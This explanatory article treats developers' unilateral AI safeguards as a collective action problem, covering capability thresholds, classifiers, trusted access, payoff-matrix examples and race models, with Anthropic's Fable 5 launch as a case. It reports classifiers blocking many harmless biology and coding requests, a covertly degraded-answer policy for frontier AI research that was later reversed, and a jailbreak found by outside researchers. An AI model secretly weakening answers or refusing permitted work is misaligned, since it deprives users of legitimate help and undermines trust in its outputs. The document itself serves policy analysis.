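# Unilateral safeguard adoption as a collective action problem among AI developers

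## What it means for one developer to restrict its model

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, write their own safety policies. Most of these policies require the company to strengthen a model's protections before going on if the model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. But a policy binds only the company that wrote it, so one developer can restrict its model while a competitor sells or gives away similar abilities without the restrictions. If all developers would be better off restricting together, but each finds it unprofitable to restrict alone, they face a collective action problem. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses that term for its own situation in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

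In April 2026, Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview off general sale. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave access for defensive work to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

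On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. This one came with classifiers, which are separate automated checks that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July because of a US government order, then put it back on sale with its classifiers in place.

Does a developer that does this lose customers? And does its restraint make anyone safer if rivals do not match it?

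A restriction can affect a developer's business and the public's safety differently, because customers and misusers are mostly different people. Most customers want to write software or draft reports, and they weigh the price, the quality and how often a classifier interrupts them. If a bank's programmers move to a competitor because of false alarms, the developer loses revenue, but the danger to the public doesn't change because the programmers were never going to attack anyone. A developer might also keep every paying customer while the few people who wanted help with an attack switch to an unrestricted model, in which case the restriction does very little for safety. Misusers don't always switch, however. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that misusers may not know which model would help them most, or may find it hard to run.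 Market share figures therefore can't show what happens to risk. Over a longer period, though, a developer's market position can affect risk. Anthropic argues that if responsible developers stop while others carry on, the responsible developers lose their ability to do safety research and those with the weakest protections set the pace.

### Thresholds, and who decides

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger protections. It is usually described in terms of what a model could help someone do. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Its higher threshold covers models that could replace the specialists, perhaps only hundreds worldwide,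 whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

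Older industries tend to start from the amount of risk they are willing to tolerate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that AI developers mostly start from a model's capabilities instead. They have little choice at present, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. Crossing a capability threshold therefore does not by itself show that a model's risk is unacceptable. Under the process described in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, a company first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if released without further safeguards. If so, it then asks whether the safeguards it has added make the model acceptable to release or to train further.

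The company answers both questions itself. At Anthropic, staff experts write a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders advises the company's leadership, which decides. Outsiders have a small role. Anthropic's policy requires an external review only when the published report leaves out important information and the model is capable enough to automate the company's own research or dramatically speed up AI progress. (Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, can request a review at other times.) Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the company as grading its own homework. They also report Anthropic's admission that its earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have triggered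 very costly measures or even a pause.

Developers usually say that they can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, not that it definitely has. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to its Claude Opus 4 model while it was still working out whether the model needed them. Anthropic (2026) later called this a "zone of ambiguity": its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it cannot argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with real participants could provide more evidence, but by the time one ends, stronger models are already out. According to Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said by August 2025 that their best models might have dangerous biology capabilities. A year later,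 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra, a model still in development, might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks.

A developer can also restrict a model that has not crossed any threshold in its main policy, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy six weeks before it announced that it was withholding the model. It rates cyber risk under a separate compliance framework, and even Claude Mythos 5.1, a later and stronger model, is in that framework's lower risk category, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Withholding Mythos Preview was the company's own judgement, and another company could have judged the same abilities differently.

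### What the developer then does

Classifiers enforce most everyday restrictions. They are AI systems, smaller than the model they guard, that read requests and answers as they pass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts cyber requests into rough zones. Some requests are plainly harmless, and some are plainly dangerous, such as a request to build a chain of software exploits. Others are ambiguous, such as a request to find security flaws, which a defender and an attacker might phrase identically. At launch, the Fable 5 classifiers blocked the dangerous and ambiguous requests, along with some that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin. It is meant to absorb mistakes and small jailbreaks (prompts that trick the safeguards), so that somebody who gets slightly past what the classifier blocks reaches only material of little use in an attack. The drawback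 is false positives, harmless requests that the classifier flags.

The developer separately chooses what to do with a flagged request. It can refuse the request or use a fallback, which means sending it to a weaker model. Anthropic sent flagged Fable 5 requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 curbs*, reports that Anthropic at first made one exception, limiting help with building frontier AI models without showing users when it did so, and that it changed its approach within about two days after researchers complained.

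Developers can offer trusted access, which means lighter restrictions for vetted users with a legitimate need. The clearest example is Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted. Glasswing partners could use it with the cyber classifiers off. Anthropic planned a similar arrangement for selected biologists, removing the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeping the cyber ones. Restricting a model therefore often means deciding which safeguards apply to which users. By October 2026, Anthropic had three tiers of access for security professionals alone.

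Limits on use do not help if somebody steals the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. A thief with a copy can run the model on other machines without the developer's classifiers. Developers therefore pair limits on use with weight security. Anthropic (2026) lists the controls it set out in 2024: several people must approve access to the weights, access is temporary, and fake weights in the system serve as bait for intruders. Anthropic does not claim that its current security standard stops sophisticated insiders or insiders controlled by a state, and it cites a judgement by RAND, an American research institute, that security against the most capable states is not yet possible.

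The bluntest measure is delay. Anthropic held Mythos-class abilities back from general users for two months while it built the Fable 5 classifiers. OpenAI's delay came earlier in a model's life. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, after the Astra finding and a security incident involving its models and the company Hugging Face. Customers see such a delay only as a later release date, but it gives rivals extra time.

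### Three kinds of rival

Both the commercial cost of a restriction and the protection it gives depend on who else offers a similar model.

Closed developers keep their model weights on their own servers and give customers access over the internet. Some of these developers have safeguards comparable to those of the restricting developer. In Anthropic's case, OpenAI is the obvious candidate, since it too has acknowledged reaching capability thresholds and requires safeguards once it does so. If such a rival blocks the same requests, neither a frustrated customer nor an attacker gains much by switching to it.

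Other closed developers protect their models less, though it is hard to tell from outside which ones. Twelve companies had published a safety policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), but publishing a policy does not mean enforcing it. Stein-Perlman found that some companies' protections against misuse looked adequate if they were switched on, and called others "opaque and dubious". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) put most of the industry far behind its strongest performers on basic transparency and governance. Developers themselves have trouble judging one another because, as Williams and colleagues observe, companies keep some safeguards confidential and a model's behaviour does not reveal all of them. Still, a closed developer with weak safeguards can soon add a classifier that applies to every user.

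An open-weight release removes that option, because anyone can download, run and modify the model. Someone running a copy can easily leave out a classifier that was meant to run alongside it. Refusals trained into the model remain in the downloaded copy, but further training can erode them, a danger that *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) illustrates with DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. (DeepSeek was not among METR's twelve.) If the developer later decides that the release was a mistake, it cannot recall the copies.

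These are kinds of release more than kinds of company. Meta, for example, assesses a model's risk based on whether it plans a closed deployment, a limited release or open weights.

### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the baseline

Suppose a shop sells fireworks without checking anyone's age, and its fireworks injure ten children a year. Its absolute risk is the total harm expected from it, which is ten injuries a year. Its marginal risk is the harm it adds compared with some other situation, called the baseline. If the baseline is a town where nobody sells fireworks, the shop adds ten injuries. But if a second shop across the road sells the same fireworks to anyone, the first may add only one, because nine of the children would have bought fireworks there and been injured anyway. In that case, the first shop would prevent only one injury a year by checking ages.

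A developer that restricts its model is in the position of the first shop, except that it does not know how many people would go to a competitor instead. Its absolute risk is the total risk that the model poses, while its marginal risk depends on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list human performance on the same task, the models available in some past year, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model as possible baselines. A company can use more than one. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, but its policy also lets it defend a release partly by pointing to the risks that other developers' systems already pose. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. Anthropic has also committed to acknowledging a high absolute risk even when its marginal share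 is small.

A fixed baseline such as 2023 does not move when a rival releases something reckless. The Frontier Model Forum considers this both a strength and a weakness, since a developer bound to a fixed baseline could fall behind competitors who accept more risk. If the baseline is whatever competitors offer today, every reckless release makes the next one look safer, even though the total danger has gone up. Several companies already allow for rivals' conduct in their policies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warned about also counting systems that a company only expects from its rivals, since each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

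## When restricting alone does not pay

A company that restricts its model while its rivals do not loses revenue from customers who switch. It also needs computing power for classifiers and staff to vet users, and it loses months of sales if it delays a release. It has to weigh these costs against any trust it gains, for example if a hospital picks its model because the model is harder to misuse.

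A restriction's benefit is the harm it prevents, but a company looking only at profit counts just the part it would have borne itself, through lawsuits, a damaged reputation or tighter regulation after a disaster. If someone uses a model to shut down a city's water supply, most of the loss falls on residents who never bought anything from the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many AI harms fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

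### Two firms, two games

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two identical firms, A and B, each choose whether to restrict their model. If only one restricts, it loses $100 million of revenue to its rival. Restricting also costs a firm $100 million in computing power, staff and delay, after subtracting what it gains in trust. A firm that restricts alone prevents only 10% of the expected harm, because most misusers go to the other firm, while the two firms prevent 90% if both restrict.

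Suppose each firm would bear $200 million of the expected harm if neither restricted. If both restrict, each avoids $180 million of harm and pays $100 million, so it comes out $80 million ahead. A firm that restricts alone avoids $20 million of harm, pays $100 million and loses another $100 million in revenue, which leaves it $180 million worse off. Its rival picks up the $100 million in revenue and avoids $20 million of harm for free. In millions of dollars, the payoffs are:

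| | B restricts | B does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A 80, B 80 | A −180, B 120 |
| A does not restrict | A 120, B −180 | A 0, B 0 |

A does better by not restricting, whatever B does. It gets 120 instead of 80 if B restricts, and 0 instead of −180 if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so neither restricts and both get 0, though each would get 80 if both restricted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both prefer joint cooperation to none.

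Now suppose each firm would bear $400 million of the harm, and nothing else changes:

| | B restricts | B does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A 260, B 260 | A −160, B 140 |
| A does not restrict | A 140, B −160 | A 0, B 0 |

A now does better by restricting if B restricts, but still does better by not restricting if B doesn't. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, in which each player's best choice is to do what the other does. The firms could settle on both restricting or get stuck with neither restricting.

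The two games have different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, B's promise to restrict is useless, because if A believes it, A's best reply is to leave its own model unrestricted and take B's customers. Somebody has to change the payoffs, and a regulator could do so by fining any firm that leaves its model unrestricted. A fine of more than $40 million would make A restrict when B does, but A would restrict alone only if the fine exceeded $180 million.

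In the assurance game, A will restrict without the threat of a fine if it is confident enough that B will too. With these payoffs, the threshold is a probability of about 57%, at which A's two choices have the same expected payoff. Independent inspections of B's safeguards might provide that confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would do better not to restrict even if it were certain that B would restrict.

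More generally, let *L* be the harm a firm would bear if nobody restricted, *a* the fraction that one firm prevents by restricting alone, *b* the fraction that both prevent together, *s* the revenue that switches and *c* the other net costs. Restricting alone pays if *aL* > *s* + *c*. Matching a rival that already restricts pays if (*b* − *a*)*L* > *s* + *c*. In the example, a firm will match its rival if *L* exceeds $250 million, but will restrict alone only if *L* exceeds $2 billion. Between those amounts, the firms are in an assurance game. Below about $111 million, even joint restriction costs the firms more than it saves them, so they have no collective action problem, although the public may have a serious one.

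### Why competition weakens the incentive

Companies in most industries have reasons to make their products safe even without an agreement with their competitors. Customers avoid dangerous products, injured people sue, and governments set rules. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that all three work less well for AI. Customers, developers and regulators all have trouble judging how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm falls on people other than the developer and its customers. Regulators need to understand the technology in detail to write good rules, and companies that dislike the rules can move to another country.

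Competition makes things worse if the first company to release a system earns more than the second, because a rival might get ahead while a company works on safety. When one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals' prospects fall, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. In the worst case, this continues until winning is barely worth it for the winner. Drug companies also gain from being first, but they haven't kept cutting safety work in this way. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, lawsuits and the market already make drug companies pay for much of the damage when a product is unsafe.

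The argument depends on an advantage to going first, which the paper concedes might not exist, because a company that arrives late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. The paper also dates from 2019, when the industry barely existed. Like most of the safety work it considers, a classifier can take time before release, but it can also drive customers away every day afterward.

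They list five factors that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to part of the payoff tables above. The first is trust, or confidence that the other company will cooperate. Companies could build trust in each other's safeguards by letting outsiders check that their classifiers are switched on and how many dangerous requests they stop. Both trust and distrust can reinforce themselves, since a company that sees a rival trusting it less has reason to trust that rival less in return.

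Cooperation also becomes more attractive when companies gain more from it jointly ("shared upside"). Two developers that told each other about new jailbreaks could both run better classifiers and together prevent more harm for the same money.

A company has low exposure if it loses little when it cooperates and its rival doesn't. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of the EU's restrictions on lead in electronics. Manufacturers that gave up lead solder had little to fear from one that kept using it, because that manufacturer couldn't sell in the EU. A developer's exposure would fall similarly if large customers refused to buy models without misuse safeguards. It would also fall if classifiers flagged fewer harmless requests, because fewer customers would have a reason to leave. In the $400 million example, if $50 million of revenue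 switched instead of $100 million, the confidence A needs would drop from 57% to 39%.

Part of that drop comes from a fourth factor, "low advantage", meaning that a company gains little by not cooperating when others do. The revenue that a restricting firm loses is the same revenue that its rival gains, so anything that keeps customers from switching reduces both the loss and the gain. OpenAI illustrates low advantage with USB connectors: a manufacturer that departs from the standard makes a product that doesn't fit most devices. A developer that omits safeguards faces no such penalty, because a model without a cyber classifier still works with everyone else's software and works better for some customers.

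The last factor, "shared downside", is how badly everyone does if nobody cooperates. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the US nuclear industry set up and paid for its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. A major attack using one company's model could likewise damage public trust in all AI developers. If developers expected this, each would count more of the harm as its own, the same change that turned the prisoner's dilemma above into an assurance game.

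The problem is also easier to solve than a single round of play suggests. Askell and colleagues note that companies that meet repeatedly can reward cooperation and retaliate when others don't cooperate, which can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt. Developers release models every few months, so they have many chances to do either, if they can tell what their rivals have done.

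### Which game are developers in?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, a news report from July 2026, bases its claim of a dilemma on a petition signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. The signatories say that no single lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". That statement fits an assurance game as well as it fits a prisoner's dilemma, since holding back alone loses money in both. The two games differ in how a company would act if it knew that its rivals would hold back.

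At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that he would prefer that, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Taken at face value, these are the preferences of players in an assurance game. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say this, because it would profit if its rivals believed it and stopped.

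Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and build a model in which either preference can arise. Two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. Progress raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's, but also risks a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profits from continuing, a firm carries on whatever its rival does. When the risk is high enough, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

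A LessWrong essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a simpler model to calculate when pausing is the better response to a rival's pause. Let *W* be the value of winning the race, *D* the size of the loss in a catastrophe and *q* the chance that whoever builds the system causes one. If the rival pauses, building alone yields *W* with probability 1 − *q* and −*D* with probability *q*, while pausing yields zero. Pausing is therefore better once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also concludes that states racing to build superintelligence face a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

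These arguments are fairly convincing for a catastrophe that would destroy the developer along with everyone else, but less so for safeguards against misuse. An attack on a hospital network, or even a biological attack that killed thousands, could leave the developer of the model in business with most of its customers. The developer would then bear only a small share of the total harm, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. So a company might be willing to join a pause to avoid extinction but decide that matching a rival's cyber classifier is not in its interest.

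Even in an assurance game, firms can fail to cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms may race until a disaster occurs if each learns only slowly that the other has stopped, because each would like to confirm that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If each also suspects strongly enough that its rival will never stop, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices in which no firm would gain by changing its choice alone. Stopping is permanent in their model, whereas a developer can switch a classifier off in an afternoon. That makes going first less dangerous for the developer, but it also gives rivals less reason to rely on the classifier staying on.

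People in a laboratory version of the race did respond to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs and chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option moved players 1.5 steps forward instead of one and earned them more immediately, but it raised their own risk of a setback. The researchers had predicted that players would choose it less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they did not. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, though this result was weaker and depended on the statistical model used. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and company boards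 may not behave like volunteers in an experiment.

### When there is no dilemma

A company would sometimes restrict its model even if it expected nobody to follow, most simply because restricting is cheap. In the $400 million example, a company that restricts alone avoids $40 million of harm to itself, so it will go ahead if its total costs, including switching, are less than that. If enough customers prefer a safer supplier, restricting could even make the company money.

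Competition can also increase investment in safety when the paying customer is the one harmed by a failure. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing businesses that buy access to a language model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. These businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits. The company that supplies the language model may still invest too little, because it can't charge for all the value its safety work creates. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, for which this mechanism is weakest because the victims of a biological attack, for example, aren't the developer's customers.

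Liability is a second way to make restricting alone worthwhile. If courts made each firm pay for attacks carried out with its own model, a firm that restricted would avoid those damages even if every attacker moved to its rival and overall harm fell little. This works like the fine in the earlier example. If each firm bears $200 million of the harm, a firm will restrict alone once doing so saves it more than $180 million in damages.

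In practice, victims would have to show which model an attacker used. The threat of liability is also weaker for the very largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which reviews research on other industries, reports that stricter liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety. It also reports that a firm's concern for its reputation, which can substitute for liability when customers can't judge safety themselves, protects people less as competition increases.

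A company may also have no close rival, in which case neither customers nor misusers can switch to another supplier. If Firm A were the only supplier in the $200 million example, and its restriction prevented 90% of the harm, restricting would cost it $100 million and avoid $180 million of harm, so it would restrict without waiting for anyone. A developer with a large lead is in roughly this position until another company catches up.

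### Unequal firms and crowded markets

Real developers differ in size, wealth and how much they fear a disaster. Suppose Firm A would bear $400 million of the harm and Firm B only $200 million, with everything else as before. A would prefer to restrict if B did, but B does better by not restricting, whatever A does. A can predict this, so neither restricts. Reassuring A would not change this, but fining B alone a little over $40 million for not restricting would turn the situation into an assurance game.

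*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes the same result on a larger scale. Each player in the model decides how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, and the risk of a catastrophe that ruins everyone depends only on the loosest restrictions that anyone chooses. A player with tighter restrictions than a rival can therefore gain by loosening them to the rival's level, without adding any danger. All players end up with the same restrictions, and the player who cares most about winning determines how strict those can be.

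It is less clear what happens as more companies join. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a later model in which firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. If the industry's total resources are fixed, adding firms shifts more of those resources to speed and makes the finished system more likely to cause a catastrophe.

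When there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she works, that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make the result safer when there are few firms.

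Polborn's earlier model gives the opposite result. Risk is highest with two players, and adding more makes them more careful, provided nobody values winning more than avoiding catastrophe. With more players, a slightly looser restriction is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for each of them. In one of his examples, winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe, and a small advantage greatly improves the chance of winning. By his formula, the risk of catastrophe is then about 42% with two players and 21% with ten, even in the safest equilibrium. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about danger. In the earlier one, all of it comes from the least careful player, and safety takes no resources away from development.

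Neither model is about classifiers or trusted access. The Chicago model fits decisions to delay training or release better than limits on what users can ask. Polborn's assumption about danger is closer to the misuse problem, since an attacker needs only one unrestricted model, but his result about extra players is hard to apply to misuse. That result requires every player, however reckless, to fear a catastrophe whose full harm it would suffer. A newcomer that expects other people to suffer most of the harm doesn't have that reason to be careful, and it can undo the restraint of everyone already in the market.

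The researchers also disagree about how rivals respond when one company holds back. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a firm in the Chicago model that credibly commits to slowing down should lead its competitors to slow down too. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), when one lab holds back slightly, its rivals slow down if the winner's prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if the prize is small. With two labs, any prize is large enough, but with four, it must be more than eight times what each lab keeps. Even when rivals slow down, they match only part of the first lab's slowdown, so one lab's restraint reduces risk much less than a rule that binds them all.

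## What safeguards cost the developer that adopts them

The examples above used an invented figure of $100 million for what restricting cost each firm. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 provides real measurements of several parts of that cost, mostly in blocked requests, computing power and weeks of delay rather than dollars.

### What happens when a classifier fires

Fable 5 checks for cyber misuse in two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. First, all traffic is screened by a probe, a simple detector that looks at Fable 5's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while working through a conversation. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a second AI model trained to recognise attacks, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation.

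When a safeguard wrongly flags a request to Fable 5, the chat apps automatically fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, which can mean a somewhat weaker answer. A business that calls Fable 5 from its own software through the API gets a refusal with a reason attached, unless it has set up a fallback in advance, and that refusal can cause the job to fail.

When there is a fallback, the customer loses only the difference in performance between the two models. That difference can be small for everyday work and large for long, difficult tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of such tasks. On the tasks Fable 5 finished without a fallback, it passed 22.8%, while Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%.

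Safeguards can also block a user late in a task. In one Anthropic test, the model tried to build exploits for the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The cyber classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 turns. Those flags were correct, but a security tester doing similar work for a client would lose access to the model partway through the job.

### How much legitimate work the classifiers block

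At launch, Anthropic said that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had tuned them to be cautious so that it could release the model safely and quickly. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

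The 5% figure is a share of sessions, so a conversation with forty requests counts once whether the classifiers flag one of them or twenty. It also includes requests that Anthropic meant to block, so it isn't a false-positive rate.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which Anthropic researchers published five months before Fable 5's release, reports a much lower figure, but for an older system, whose classifiers refused 0.05% of queries in ordinary traffic. The system card also gives some very small percentages, but they don't measure fallbacks either. For example, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.49% in the chat app. Anthropic ran that test with model switching on, so a prompt that Opus 4.8 answered presumably didn't count as refused.

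Outside tests found far more blocking in some subjects. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester, seconds0, put 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test to Fable 5 in June 2026. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. With only 15 questions per subject, the exact rates are uncertain, but the differences between subjects are too large to be chance.

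The same test found no blocks on 15 computer security questions, but Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The results probably differ because the cyber classifiers react more to hands-on work than to textbook knowledge.

An average doesn't show this concentration. Suppose Anthropic's customers run 10,000 sessions, including 400 by biologists and security specialists. If the classifiers interrupt 90% of the specialists' sessions and 1% of the rest, they interrupt 360 specialist sessions and 96 others, or 4.6% of the total, which fits the launch figure. But the classifiers interrupt specialists at about twenty times that rate. If all the specialists left, the average would drop to 1% even though the classifiers had not improved.

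These shares are invented, but Vals AI's results show the same pattern. Fable 5's overall score was 75.14% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 74.92% when each refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures cut Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

### Stricter in July, looser in August

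The US government ordered Fable 5 off the market in June after Amazon reported that its researchers had found a way to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Before the model returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases, but warned that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, so its customers got more false positives because the company closed a gap it did not consider dangerous.

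it-daily's *False Positives* collected developers' reports of what this looked like in practice. In one case, Fable 5 would not check source code for unused lines without first switching to Opus. Programmers working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to have the most trouble, and words such as "unsafe" and "hook" could set off the classifier. "Unsafe" is a standard keyword in Rust, so it turns up in plenty of harmless programs. These reports don't give a rate, but programmers are among the main customers for a model like Fable 5, so even a modest rise in coding false positives could cost Anthropic more than blocking every question about giraffes.

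In biology, by contrast, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced a retrained classifier that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products in testing. Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and had asked outside experts for comments.

People using the chat apps to understand a lab result or study for an exam probably gained most from the revision. API customers who had not set up a fallback also gained, because each false positive had given them a refusal instead of an answer. Programmers would have noticed less difference, because the revision dealt with biology and most of their complaints were about the cyber classifier.

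Professional biologists gained little, because requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If biology fallbacks fell from 100 to 15, most of the remaining 15 may well have come from people who use the model professionally.

The remaining fallbacks did become less of a drawback, because by August the weaker model was Claude Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks.

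### The restriction users could not see

The hidden limit on help with building frontier AI models affected very little traffic, but it caused more anger than all of Fable 5's other launch restrictions. Anthropic planned to weaken the model's answers by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's activations or making small changes to its weights.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Although the restriction also protected Anthropic's lead, the company's stated reason was that Fable 5 might speed up other developers whose models posed similar risks but lacked comparable safeguards.

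Within hours, researchers found the description on page 13 of a 319-page document. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour.

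Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did. A spokesperson told Goldman "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

Anthropic expected that making a hidden safeguard visible would increase false positives for a while. Its explanation, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), was that users who see each block can keep rewording a request until it gets through. The developer therefore has to block a wider range of requests than it would with a hidden safeguard, which can cause more false positives.

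Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thinks open fallbacks are still the better choice, even if they happen ten times as often. Under the hidden policy, anyone who got a strange answer about machine learning could suspect sabotage, however unlikely it was. That seems right, and it means the fallback rate can leave out a large part of a safeguard's downsides. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

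### Conditions on customers

Anthropic also requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 prompts and answers for 30 days, including businesses that reach the model through another company's cloud service. Anthropic says it does not train models on this data, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. It keeps the data to catch attacks spread over many requests that each look innocent alone. The data also helps Anthropic find false positives.

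This condition can matter more than any classifier to a customer with confidential material. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have held a copy of the secret test questions.

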